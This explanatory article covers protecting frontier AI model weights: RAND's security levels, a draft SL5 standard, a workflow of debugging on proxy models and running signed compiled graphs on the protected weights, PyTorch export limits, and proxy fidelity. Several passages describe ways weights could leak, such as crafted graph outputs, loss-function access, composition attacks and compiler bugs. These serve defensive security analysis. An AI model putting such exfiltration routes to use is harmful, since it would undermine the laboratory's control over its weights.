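# Writing research code on stand-in models and running only compiled graphs on protected AI weights

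## What is the workflow, and what is it meant to prevent?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training and fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies the weights effectively has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research institute RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen copy. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also need the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but RAND thought the weights might reveal it.

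People inside a laboratory often run code against the weights to train the model further, measure it, or examine what happens inside it. They usually work interactively, typing a few lines and looking at the result before typing more. A draft security standard from March 2026 would forbid this for the most capable models. Researchers could continue under such a ban by writing and debugging their code on a small or openly available stand-in, called a proxy model. They would then turn the finished code into a fixed list of mathematical operations and send that list to run on the protected weights, without ever opening a session on the machine that holds them. If a bug appeared only on the real model, however, the researcher could not inspect it there.

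No laboratory appears to have published an account of running this whole workflow on frontier weights. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary use of its individual parts and from other fields, which have built similar arrangements for data that researchers are not allowed to see.

### Three operations, run two ways

Suppose a calculation multiplies an input x by a weight w, adds a second weight b, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative (neural networks use this last operation constantly, under the name ReLU). Let x be 3, w be 2 and b be −10. In eager execution, which is how most people write research code in the PyTorch library, each line runs as soon as the program reaches it:

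```
h = w * x      # runs now: h is 6
h = h + b      # runs now: h is -4
y = relu(h)    # runs now: y is 0
```

The researcher can stop after any line and print h. If −4 looks wrong, the fault is in the first two lines and takes seconds to find. The researcher can also surround these lines with ordinary Python, such as a loop, code that saves results to a file, or a call to a web service.

A computation graph records the same operations without running them:

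```
inputs:  x, w, b
n1 = mul(w, x)
n2 = add(n1, b)
n3 = relu(n2)
output:  n3
```

The record contains no values yet, but it is self-contained, so a machine that doesn't have the researcher's program can fill in x, w and b, run the graph and return 0. It returns only that final result, so a researcher who also wants to see the intermediate value −4 has to list n2 among the outputs before sending the graph. In a real model, x, w and b are tensors, which are arrays that may hold millions of numbers, and the graph may have thousands of operations.

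The workflow depends on w and b being blanks. The same graph can take the proxy's weights during testing and the protected weights later, provided the sizes match. They will not match if the proxy is a smaller model and the graph has the proxy's dimensions written into it.

### From the proxy to the protected model

A researcher might want to measure how strongly one layer of a protected model responds to prompts that contain a lie. She first picks a proxy, which could be an open model of similar design or a smaller copy of the protected architecture with random weights. She can use the open model to check whether her measurement makes sense, because it behaves like a language model, but she can use the random copy only to check whether the code runs. With either proxy, she writes her code in eager mode, where each operation runs immediately, so she can use a debugger, print statements and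 any other tools she likes.

She then tests the code more thoroughly than she otherwise would, including on very long and very short prompts, because a failure on the protected side will be far harder to diagnose. Once the code passes, an export tool traces it and saves the operations as a graph. She may first have to rewrite any part whose control flow depends on values known only when the code runs. It would be sensible to run the graph on the proxy too and compare its outputs with those of the eager code.

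The graph then goes to a gate, where software can compare every operation in it with an approved list and check what the graph would return and how large that output would be. A human reviewer may also read the graph. If it passes, the gate attaches a cryptographic signature, which is a code computed from the file with a secret key. If even one bit of the file changes afterward, the signature no longer matches.

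The machines that hold the protected weights verify the signature, fill in the blanks, compile the graph into instructions for the many chips that a frontier model runs across, and run it. They send back a small output, which for this experiment might be one average per group of prompts. If the run fails, the researcher gets an error and perhaps a few statistics, then tries to reproduce the fault on the proxy. A laboratory would presumably keep some emergency route to the real system for faults that nobody can reproduce.

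### What ordinary research code exposes

The workflow would replace an interactive arrangement in which the researcher's Python process runs beside the unencrypted weights. That process can read the weights, write to disk and open network connections, and so can each of the many libraries it has loaded. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading AI laboratories at up to billions of lines.

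RAND collected examples of security failures in this software. In December 2022, attackers replaced torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's preview release, with a malicious package that stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A flaw that came to light a year later in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that much research code imports, let outsiders run code remotely. LeftoverLocals, a graphics chip flaw revealed in January 2024, let one process read memory belonging to another, possibly including weights. RAND judged that the basic platforms, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and Nvidia's CUDA, are too sprawling or too flexible to count as reliably secure. It presents none of these cases as a theft of frontier weights, so they are evidence of how vulnerable the software is, but offer little evidence of how often anyone has exploited it to steal them.

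The other weak point is the researcher. An attacker who bribes or threatens her, or takes over her laptop, gets whatever access her session has. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

Removing direct read access to the weight file is not enough, because narrower forms of access can still leak all the weights. In one of RAND's examples, a function returns a single weight by its position, and someone who calls it often enough gets all of them. In another, a function lets an engineer run the model with any loss function (the score that training tries to lower) and returns the loss, which can also be used to extract the weights. RAND also noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gives users full access to the weights.

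The RAND report offered three remedies. A laboratory can restrict people to functions that its security team has reviewed, such as text in and text out. It can let approved people run any code, but with a hard cap on total output. In RAND's example, the cap is below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. Or it can put a copy on an isolated network in a room that no storage device enters or leaves, and let engineers work there without restrictions on what they run. The proxy-and-graph workflow is closest to the first remedy, except that the security team would approve new functions every day instead of maintaining a short list.

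That difference is also the best argument for it. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought tighter interfaces would ease the conflict. If researchers can submit graphs, a large team can experiment on a model even though almost none of its members can access the weights directly.

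### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a laboratory needs depends on which attackers it expects. RAND grouped attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for defending against each group.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | One thing RAND asks for around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
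| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Limits on output rate, enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Except in production use, a completely isolated network |

At SL4, RAND also asks for confidential computing, in which the processor runs code inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read. This restricts debugging even when no one uses graphs. According to the *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic hosts, breakpoints and traces do not work inside such an area. The area does provide a signed proof of which code it is running. At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the service available. Its example is refusing to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical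 production fault.

In 2024 RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They argued most over measures that would greatly reduce productivity, and a ban on interactive work with the weights is one of those.

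### What a fixed graph takes away, and what it leaves

The compiled graph contains no Python code, so it cannot import a library or start another program. It also cannot open a file or a network connection, provided the format has no operations for doing so. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, does have operations that read and write files, and its security policy tells users to think of graphs as programs, so running an untrusted graph amounts to running untrusted code. The protection therefore comes from the list of operations that the gate allows.

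The workflow also prevents an attacker from improvising. Someone with stolen credentials and a live session can look around, find something odd and follow it up within a minute. If they can only submit graphs, each attempt has to pass the gate and leaves a copy for investigators.

The returned outputs are the most obvious remaining way for weights to leak. If the last line of the small graph above were "output: n3, w", the graph would still be valid, and it would compile, run and return the weight. A checker should catch anything that crude, but it will have more trouble with a graph that scales a few weights down, adds them to a legitimate-looking average and returns the sum.

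The compiler and the runtime, which turn the graph into chip instructions and execute them, also remain. Both are large programs that run next to the weights, and under this workflow they take input from people who are not trusted with the weights. A bug in how the compiler handles an unusual tensor shape could let a crafted graph do something the format forbids. The compiler and runtime are still a smaller target than Python and all its libraries. How much smaller depends on how many operations the gate allows, and each restriction rules out something a researcher may want to do.

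The workflow also does not protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how, unlike weights, is not contained in a single file but is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. The researcher's code, including the ideas in it, stays on the proxy side.

### The draft SL5 standard

The ban on interactive work comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from the AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's statement of purpose, says that current best practice at the laboratories falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI begins to automate AI research. The group wants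 laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to.

The attacker in the draft has the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against this attacker, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it are Weight Enclaves, further isolated zones that each occupy a single facility. Anything that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, interpretability and ordinary use of the model. Enclaves block all code by default and allow a program in only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also prohibits interactive coding environments inside enclaves.

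The rules are much looser outside the enclaves but still on the closed network, where researchers can prototype with code that has not been through full human review. In the draft, this arrangement is meant particularly for AIs that do research. A protected model running in its enclave writes experiments, which then run outside it in confined machines with few privileges. Lower-risk models also run outside the enclaves, so a proxy would run there too, and the researcher debugging on it may often be an AI.

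The draft asks for tested and signed code but doesn't require graphs, so an ordinary Python script that passed the tests and carried the signature would comply. Graphs are a practical choice because somebody has to check the code each time an experiment changes, and a short list of known operations is far easier to check than a script that can import anything.

The draft comes nearest to the idea in its rule on code authentication, which extends signing down to operator binaries, the compiled routines that carry out single operations on the chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that signing each routine is not enough, because an attacker who controls the host computer could combine harmless operations into a channel that leaks data, which they call a composition attack. One defence they suggest is to have the chip's firmware confirm that operations run in an approved sequence, and a signed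 graph is more or less such a sequence. The other is to allow only fused kernels, single routines that each perform several operations, after verifying that they leak nothing alone or in combination.

Neither defence is ready. The draft says that current chips have no mechanism against composition attacks, and its appendix lists as an open question whether workload integrity mechanisms of this kind are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Those four tasks are most of what anyone does with a model's weights. The standard would therefore impose the ban before anyone has shown that the mechanisms that might make it tolerable can support this work.

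A sceptic could also ask why the ban is necessary, since the draft already puts a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, as a backstop if everything else fails. At SL3, RAND was willing to let trusted people run arbitrary code behind a cap. Part of the answer must be that weights are not the only target, since a cryptographic key is small enough to get out under any cap. The draft also aims to protect the integrity of models, and someone who can run arbitrary code beside the weights may be able to alter them without sending out any data. In addition, the limit works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the enclave, an assumption stated in the draft. These are decent reasons for controlling the code as well as the data leaving the enclave. They are weaker reasons for requiring signing before every experiment, and the draft includes no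 estimate of how much research time that would take up.

### Where the laboratories stand

SL5 is well beyond present practice. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places them below level 3. Both articles rely on unnamed people, not the companies, for these ratings.

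Anthropic uses a different scale. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced a security standard called ASL-3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. The two standards differ on insiders, the threat that matters here. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new text as covering insider threats again and recommending RAND's SL4 to the whole industry. Recommending SL4 is weaker than promising to meet it, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

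OpenAI and Google do not appear to have said publicly in late 2026 where they place themselves on RAND's scale. The last comparison of their plans is Nevo's, from 2025. At that time, Google DeepMind was planning SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

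## How does eagerly written code become a graph that can run elsewhere?

An export tool makes the graph by running the researcher's program once and recording each tensor operation. PyTorch's tool for this is torch.export. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) explains that the recording keeps tensor arithmetic, while almost everything else turns into a constant or disappears. Most of the difficulty with export comes from this.

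### What tracing records

Before the run, the tool swaps every tensor for a fake tensor, which has a shape and a data type but holds no numbers. Python then executes the program as usual. When it reaches a multiplication, a substitute version of the operation works out the shape of the answer without doing the arithmetic and returns a new fake tensor of that shape, and the tool adds a line to the graph. Every operation needs such a substitute. For example, when the program uses a list of ten row numbers to pick rows from a table of 1,000 rows and 64 columns, the substitute returns a fake tensor of ten rows and 64 columns, whichever rows are on the list.

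Ordinary Python values go into the graph as constants, which PyTorch calls specialisation. In an example from the documentation, a function computes y + 7 and adds the result to a tensor. If y is 3 during tracing, the graph contains a single instruction to add 10. Running the graph later with y set to 4 produces an error. A learning rate or a layer number also becomes a constant, as does a random number drawn with Python's own generator, which would then be identical in every run.

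Tracing turns a loop over 80 layers into 80 copies of its body, one after another. When an if-statement depends on a Python setting, the graph includes only the branch that ran, so a graph traced with debugging off doesn't contain the code under `if debug:`.

By default the tool also fixes the shape of every input. The researcher can declare that a dimension, such as the number of prompts, may vary, and the tool then writes a symbol instead of a fixed size. It never lets the weights' dimensions vary, so a graph traced on a smaller proxy will not fit the protected model. The researcher has to trace a fake copy of the model with the protected model's dimensions, which requires knowing those dimensions but not having the weights.

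Finally, the tool saves the graph to a file. The file also stores the weights that the model had during export, in this case the proxy's, so the protected side has to replace them with its own. PyTorch 2.14, released in September 2026, has an interface that could do this. It lets a program that loads a compiled model supply the weights itself, and the model then skips loading its own. The developers built the interface so that several models could share one copy of the weights in memory, but the workflow needs much the same ability to supply weights from outside.

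### Why the graph cannot fall back to Python

Many researchers know tracing from torch.compile, which they use to speed up code. It accepts far more code than torch.export does. When it meets a line it cannot capture, it compiles the graph recorded so far, lets Python run the line, and starts a new graph after it. This is called a graph break. PyTorch's *torch.compile Troubleshooting* lists common causes, including if-statements that depend on tensor values, many built-in Python functions, and printing. The program still gives an answer, but more slowly, so its author may not notice the breaks. The tracer's developers designed it this way. Capturing whole programs in one graph was not the goal, according to *TorchDynamo*, an early description of the tracer.

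torch.export has no such fallback. PyTorch's export tutorial gives the reason, which is that handling a graph break means running the unsupported operation in Python, and an exported program has to work without Python. JAX, Google's rival library, has a similar rule. Its export function captures the whole computation, and ordinary Python code that branches on a tensor's value raises an error during tracing.

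The machines with the protected weights would have no Python for research code to fall back on. In principle, the enclave could run the first graph and send the intermediate result to the researcher's Python, which would process it and send it back for a second graph to continue. But every break between graphs would then send a tensor across the boundary. For 8 prompts of 4,000 tokens in a model 16,384 numbers wide, the activations after one layer (the intermediate values that the model computes there) take up about a gigabyte at two bytes per number. The gate is meant to keep outputs small, so it could hardly allow a transfer of that size each time a line of code had not been rewritten to fit in the graph.

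Researchers can at least find graph breaks early by setting `fullgraph=True` in torch.compile, which turns every break into an error. PyTorch's *Use fullgraph=True to Identify and Eliminate Graph Breaks* (2025) recommends this setting for testing. For each break, it suggests rewriting the line that causes it, moving that line outside the compiled region, or wrapping it in a custom operator.

A custom operator is a function that the compiler does not look inside. The researcher supplies a substitute that gives the output shape, and the graph records only the operator's name. This gets almost any code past the tracer, but the operator's actual code still has to be on the protected machine when the graph runs, and it could be C++ that does anything. Each custom operator would therefore need its own review and signature, which is worthwhile for a routine that hundreds of experiments share but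 hardly worthwhile for code a researcher has just written.

### A training step that skips bad updates

In training, the gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error, and its norm is a single number for its overall size. A bad batch of data can produce an enormous gradient that damages the model, so training code often skips the update when the norm exceeds a threshold. Here is an eager version for a model with only one layer, which is simple enough that the gradient fits on one line (`@` multiplies matrices):

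```
def step(w, x, target):
    error = x @ w - target
    grad = x.T @ error / len(x)
    if grad.norm() > 1.0:
        return w                  # skip this update
    return w - 0.1 * grad
```

With a batch of 32 examples, tracing gets this far:

```
n1 = matmul(x, w)
n2 = sub(n1, target)
n3 = transpose(x)
n4 = matmul(n3, n2)
n5 = div(n4, 32)
n6 = norm(n5)
n7 = greater(n6, 1.0)
```

The batch size has become the constant 32, which is fine if it never changes. The if-statement is a bigger problem because Python must evaluate its condition as true or false to choose a branch, and n7 is a fake tensor that holds no data. torch.compile would break the graph here, compute the actual norm and let Python choose the branch, but torch.export stops with an error.

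The usual fix is a conditional operator, which puts the choice inside the graph:

```
def step(w, x, target):
    error = x @ w - target
    grad = x.T @ error / len(x)
    return torch.cond(
        grad.norm() > 1.0,
        lambda w, grad: w.clone(),        # skip: copy the old weights
        lambda w, grad: w - 0.1 * grad,   # update
        (w, grad),
    )
```

The tool now traces and stores both branches, and the machine picks one when the graph runs. According to the documentation in PyTorch's source code, the branches must return tensors of the same shape and data type and must not change their inputs in place. Ordinary PyTorch optimisers change the weights in place, so a researcher would have to rewrite the update as a function that returns new weights. A program exported with torch.export also must not update a model's parameters. The example avoids this restriction by taking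 w as an ordinary input.

Because the new weights are now an output of the graph, a checker would normally reject them. To allow training, the gate would need to distinguish outputs that the machine stores inside the enclave from outputs it sends to the researcher.

One way to skip an update without a conditional is to multiply the gradient by a factor that is 0 for a skip and 1 otherwise. This exports without errors but fails when the gradient contains an infinity, which is when skipping matters most. Zero times infinity gives "not a number", and the update that should have been skipped ruins the weights. The operator `torch.where` is safer because it computes the results for both cases and keeps only one.

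The conditional operator, torch.cond, is fairly new. An older PyTorch documentation page described it as a prototype that did not support training. The example might have worked anyway, since it computes the gradient before it reaches the conditional. PyTorch 2.14 added torch.switch, which chooses among many branches. That version also lets a GPU run a recorded loop whose number of repetitions depends on the data, up to a fixed maximum. Researchers can therefore express more kinds of choice in a graph than they could a year earlier, but they still have to write every possible branch before the run.

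### How much real code can be captured?

In *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* (ezyang, 2025), Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer at Meta, assessed torch.compile for teams considering it for large training runs. He reported that typical programs ran 1.5 to 2 times faster with it. Compiling a model ahead of time, so that it could run without the original program, worked for inference (using a trained model) but was still in development for training. He considered JAX years ahead at using a compiler to spread a model over many chips. He generally did not expect tracing to work on code that engineers had already optimised by hand to run on many chips.

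The most precise numbers since then come from PyTorch's *Nested Graph Breaks* (2026), but they are easy to misread. If one function calls another and the inner one contains a line that torch.compile cannot capture, the graph used to break again at every level of the call. One bad line ten levels deep could cause about ten breaks. A new feature lets compilation resume inside the inner function, which removes the duplicates. The team tried it on 82 open-source benchmark models with graph breaks:

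| Model | Breaks before | Breaks after |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer (language) | 6 | 2 |
| DistilGPT2 (language) | 7 | 5 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 7 | 5 |
| FCOS (object detection) | 19 | 12 |
| GCN (graph neural network) | 9 | 9 |

In the post, 81 of the 82 models count as passing, but five of those failed both with and without the feature, so the figure means that only one model got worse. Export requires zero breaks, and none of the models listed in the post reached that. The feature improves how torch.compile recovers after a break, but torch.export never recovers from one. These results show that everyday PyTorch code often contains lines a tracer cannot capture, but not that export is getting easier. They also can't be used to estimate what share of models have no breaks, because the team picked models that were known to have them.

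PyTorch's *Toward Agent-Friendly Dynamo* (2026) covers frontier training frameworks more directly. Work with these frameworks exposed four kinds of problem in Dynamo, the part of torch.compile that analyses Python code. The first was gaps in its support for the Python language. For example, Dynamo could call a certain kind of function object but could not use it as a dictionary key. The others were vague error messages, bugs, and poor support for combinations of PyTorch's own features, such as its tool for splitting a model across chips. According to the post, Dynamo's coverage of Python grew by accident, and the team does not know which parts are missing.

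The team has been systematically closing gaps in Dynamo's support for Python, and the pass rate on a set of Python's own tests rose from 38 to 45 percent in the first four to six weeks of merged changes. The tests ran with `fullgraph=True`, so any graph break counted as a failure. That makes the pass rate more relevant to export than the break counts are, but the tests include Python features that research code seldom uses. The pass rate also probably understates what torch.export can handle, because the export documentation recommends a mode in which the normal Python interpreter runs the program and gaps in Dynamo do not matter. Choosing a branch by a tensor's value is a problem in either mode.

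The strongest evidence that training code can be captured comes from PyTorch's *Making PT2 Symbolic Tracing Reliable for Distributed Workloads* (July 2026), which describes capturing an entire training step of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, as one graph. The graph had to include the gradient calculation, the weight update and the communication between chips, and it had to work for batches of varying size. At first, every layer of the software either stopped with an error or silently replaced a variable size with a fixed number. The silent replacement is worse for this workflow, because the resulting graph is correct only for the size used in tracing. The developers needed 11 fixes to trace the whole step properly.

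This is progress beyond what Yang described eleven months earlier, though under favourable conditions. The training code came from TorchTitan, PyTorch's own library for large models, and compiler maintainers did the repairs. The published tests are also small. PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) used the same graph-based trainer with Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V3, and every run used eight H100 chips.

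Those runs captured graphs to speed up training, which doesn't require a graph to leave the process that made it. Version 2.14 also took a step toward portable training graphs. Previously, each process in a training job compiled the model for itself, and the graph could include a particular chip's number or a reference to a live communication group, either of which made the graph impossible to save. With an optional new setting, one process can compile the model ahead of time and write a file that every chip loads at startup. TorchTitan's experimental trainer works this way. No other published system seems closer to the protected half of the workflow, although the trainer doesn't involve protected weights or a gate.

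### Which research exports easily

Running a model on a batch of text exports well because it uses the same tensor operations every time. Generating text is slightly harder because the model stops when it produces an end marker, and the number of tokens before that isn't known in advance. The graph can either loop up to a maximum length or produce one token per call, with a small approved program on the protected side calling it repeatedly.

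Fixed interventions on activations are nearly as easy. Interpretability researchers often add a chosen vector to the activations at one layer, set part of a layer to zero, or measure how strongly the activations point in some direction, all of which take only a little tensor arithmetic. The main nuisance is specialisation. If the vector is an input tensor, the researcher can change it without exporting again, but a layer number written as a Python integer becomes a constant in the exported graph. To test all 80 layers of a model, she could export 80 graphs and send each of them through the gate. She could also write one graph that adds the vector at every layer, scaled by a number from an input list, and set that number to 1 for the layer she wants and 0 for the others. This takes more thought to write but needs only one approval.

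Work is harder to export when the next step depends on what the last one found. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar behaviour might notice something odd in one layer and only then decide which part of the model to examine. A program that automatically searches a model's components works in much the same way. If the possible next steps are few and known, conditional operators can cover them. Otherwise, the experiment has to be split into a series of graphs, and a person or program on the research side reads the results of each before choosing the next.

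In reinforcement learning with outside tools, the model writes some text, waits while another program runs its code or searches the web, reads the result and continues. A later training step adjusts the weights according to how well it did. The model's own computation can be compiled into graphs, but the wait for the outside program can't. In PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026), developers compiled both the part that generates answers and the part that trains on them, and cut ten training steps from 446 seconds to 70. The model was tiny, with 0.6 billion parameters, and the post does not mention any outside tools. The surrounding loop can stay in Python, as it does in the reinforcement learning framework verl. According to verl's *TorchTitan Backend*, verl keeps its own training loop, data handling and loss function, while TorchTitan builds and optimises the model.

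A laboratory could divide the work at about the same place. The loop would run outside the enclave, receive the model's text, call the tools, and send back their results and a score. Researchers could then change the tools or the scoring as freely as they do now. They would need a new graph only to change how the training step uses the scores.

The code that engineers write by hand to spread a model over thousands of chips is the hardest to turn into a graph. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B* discusses recording the training of that model as a CUDA graph, and calls capturing a full iteration "extremely challenging", in part because the software is so complex. In a November 2025 run, NVIDIA did capture the forward and backward passes, which compute the model's output and then the gradient. But a CUDA graph is a list of routines for a GPU to launch within a running process, so a researcher could not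 send it to another machine.

It may be possible to avoid this problem without tracing the hand-written code. Yang's 2025 post describes a goal for PyTorch in which researchers write a program as if for a single machine and a compiler adds the communication between chips. If that works, researchers would export only the single-machine program, and the protected side would adapt it to its own hardware.

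His later essay, *PyTorch: a reference language* (2026), relies less on the compiler. A team keeps a readable version of its training step for research and has a language model write a separate, fast version for production. A checking program then confirms that the two are equivalent, either by running both and comparing the results bit by bit or by capturing both as graphs and comparing their structure. Yang calls the recipe promising but does not say that any laboratory uses it. It would help when weights are protected, because neither check needs the real weights. The laboratory would still have to change both versions and check them again whenever an experiment changed the training step.

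## What does a test on a small or open model show about the protected one?

Equivalence checks like the ones Yang describes can show that two programs compute the same thing, but not that a result from one model holds for another. If a researcher's code averages over the wrong dimension, tests on the proxy will probably expose the mistake, because it is in the code. If her code is right but the larger model works differently inside, every test on the proxy could pass and her conclusion about the larger model could still be wrong.

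### Three kinds of proxy

A laboratory could make a copy of the protected architecture with fewer, narrower layers of the same types. The researcher could instead download an open-weight model with a different architecture. Or the laboratory could build a model with the protected model's exact dimensions but random weights.

| Proxy | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
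| Shrunken copy | Code that mishandles unusual parts of the architecture | Faults and findings that depend on size | One GPU, plus any training |
| Open-weight model | Methods that fail on a real, trained model | Faults in code for parts the open model lacks | One or two GPUs for most sizes |
| Full shape, random weights | Wrong shapes, bad splits across chips, lack of memory | Anything that depends on what the model has learned | Nearly the protected model's own hardware |

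Suppose the protected model is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A researcher who writes code to switch off one expert can't test it on an open model that has no experts. The researcher could run every line of that code on a small copy with two layers and four experts, which takes minutes to make if its weights are random. But unless the laboratory trains the copy, it is useful only for testing the code.

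Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, argue in *Position* that regulators should require every frontier laboratory to publish such a trained copy, an "analog model" with 0.5 to 5 percent of its large model's parameters. They estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. That looks too low, because they also want the copy trained on the same data as the large model. Their budget has 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training, enough for roughly 170 billion tokens at 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, while large models train on trillions. But even fifty times the sum would be only about 5 percent of the frontier training budget they assume, so a laboratory that wanted a good trained copy could afford one.

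Open-weight models come already trained and can run on modest hardware. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran 11 of them, with up to 72 billion parameters, on two 48-gigabyte GPUs, though they had to compress the two largest to four bits per weight.

The full-shape model needs the most hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes, so just holding it takes 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. (Fake tensors avoid this, but they don't compute any values.) Its results can also look more meaningful than they are. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into supposedly interpretable features, on both trained models and models with random weights. In many settings,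 the standard quality scores were similar. A researcher who gets respectable scores on random weights has therefore learned very little about whether her analysis works. The experiment is more useful as a control, which Heap and colleagues recommend running routinely. If a result also appears with random weights, it probably doesn't reflect anything the model learned.

### A faithful proxy gives away the design

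The more closely a proxy matches the protected model, the more its users learn about how the protected model is built. A shrunken copy shows the layer types and how they connect. A full-shape copy also shows the exact dimensions, which anyone who exports a graph for the protected model needs anyway.

A laboratory may want to keep a model's design secret as well as its weights. The *Confidential Inference Paper* lists a model's architecture, along with its weights, as something to protect. The assets covered in Thiergart and colleagues' draft include research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights explains that a design can be more valuable than any one set of weights because a thief with the resources to train models can reuse it for several generations of models. The report adds that outsiders may infer part of a design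 from benchmark results, the model's outputs and how long it takes to respond.

Under the draft SL5 standard, proxies would stay on the closed network, so mostly the laboratory's own staff would learn the design from them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how tightly the laboratory guards its ideas. RAND allows for an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights only at level 2, where managers judge who needs to know. Such a laboratory could give a scaled-down copy of the model to every researcher who has a use for it. At level 3 for insights, RAND calls for formal compartments with their own access lists, and gives novel architecture designs as one example of what to separate. In its illustration, a researcher from another compartment receives a sanitised summary, which is not enough to debug code.

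Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their size window keeps the large model's exact scale and architecture ambiguous. The window does leave the scale uncertain, since an 8-billion-parameter analog could stand in for a model with anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. The argument is weaker for architecture, because they also require the analog to come from the same or a closely matching family.

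A laboratory could hide the protected model's dimensions from most researchers by running the final export on a trusted build server that stores them. Researchers would write code that reads every size from a settings file. However, when an export failed, the error message would tend to contain the hidden sizes.

### Small training runs as a guide to large ones

Researchers have for years used small models to predict how large ones will train. Teams training large models had reported instabilities that did not appear in smaller runs with the same settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reports that raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, can cause two of these instabilities in small models. Fixes that had worked on large models also worked on the small ones.

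One of the failures involves attention logits, the raw scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. If they grow too large, the model puts all its weight on a single token and training breaks down. Wortsman and colleagues noticed that every run whose largest score exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and used it to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a maximum score close to their prediction.

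A single small run with the large model's settings would have shown none of this. The prediction needed several model sizes, a range of learning rates and a quantity that changed smoothly enough to extrapolate. It worked only for slow divergence, and the study did not cover sudden spikes in the loss. Also, 4.8 billion parameters is far below frontier scale.

Laboratories also use small models to choose training data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe this practice as routine at frontier companies and test it with 23 data recipes. They ranked the recipes by training a 125-million-parameter model on each, then compared that ranking with one from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each recipe. When the small model was trained at a commonly used learning rate, 0.0003, the rankings disagreed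 severely. With a very small learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95, where 1 means the same order.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. The change in the loss on test data is roughly

```
change in loss ≈ −η·a + ½·η²·c
```

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update from a dataset lines up with what would help on the test data, and c measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Take a dataset A with a = 1 and c = 10, and a dataset B with a = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, and the order flips. Wang and colleagues saw a real flip of this kind on a single small model after only a slight change in learning rate. A very small rate makes the second term negligible, which leaves a more stable comparison.

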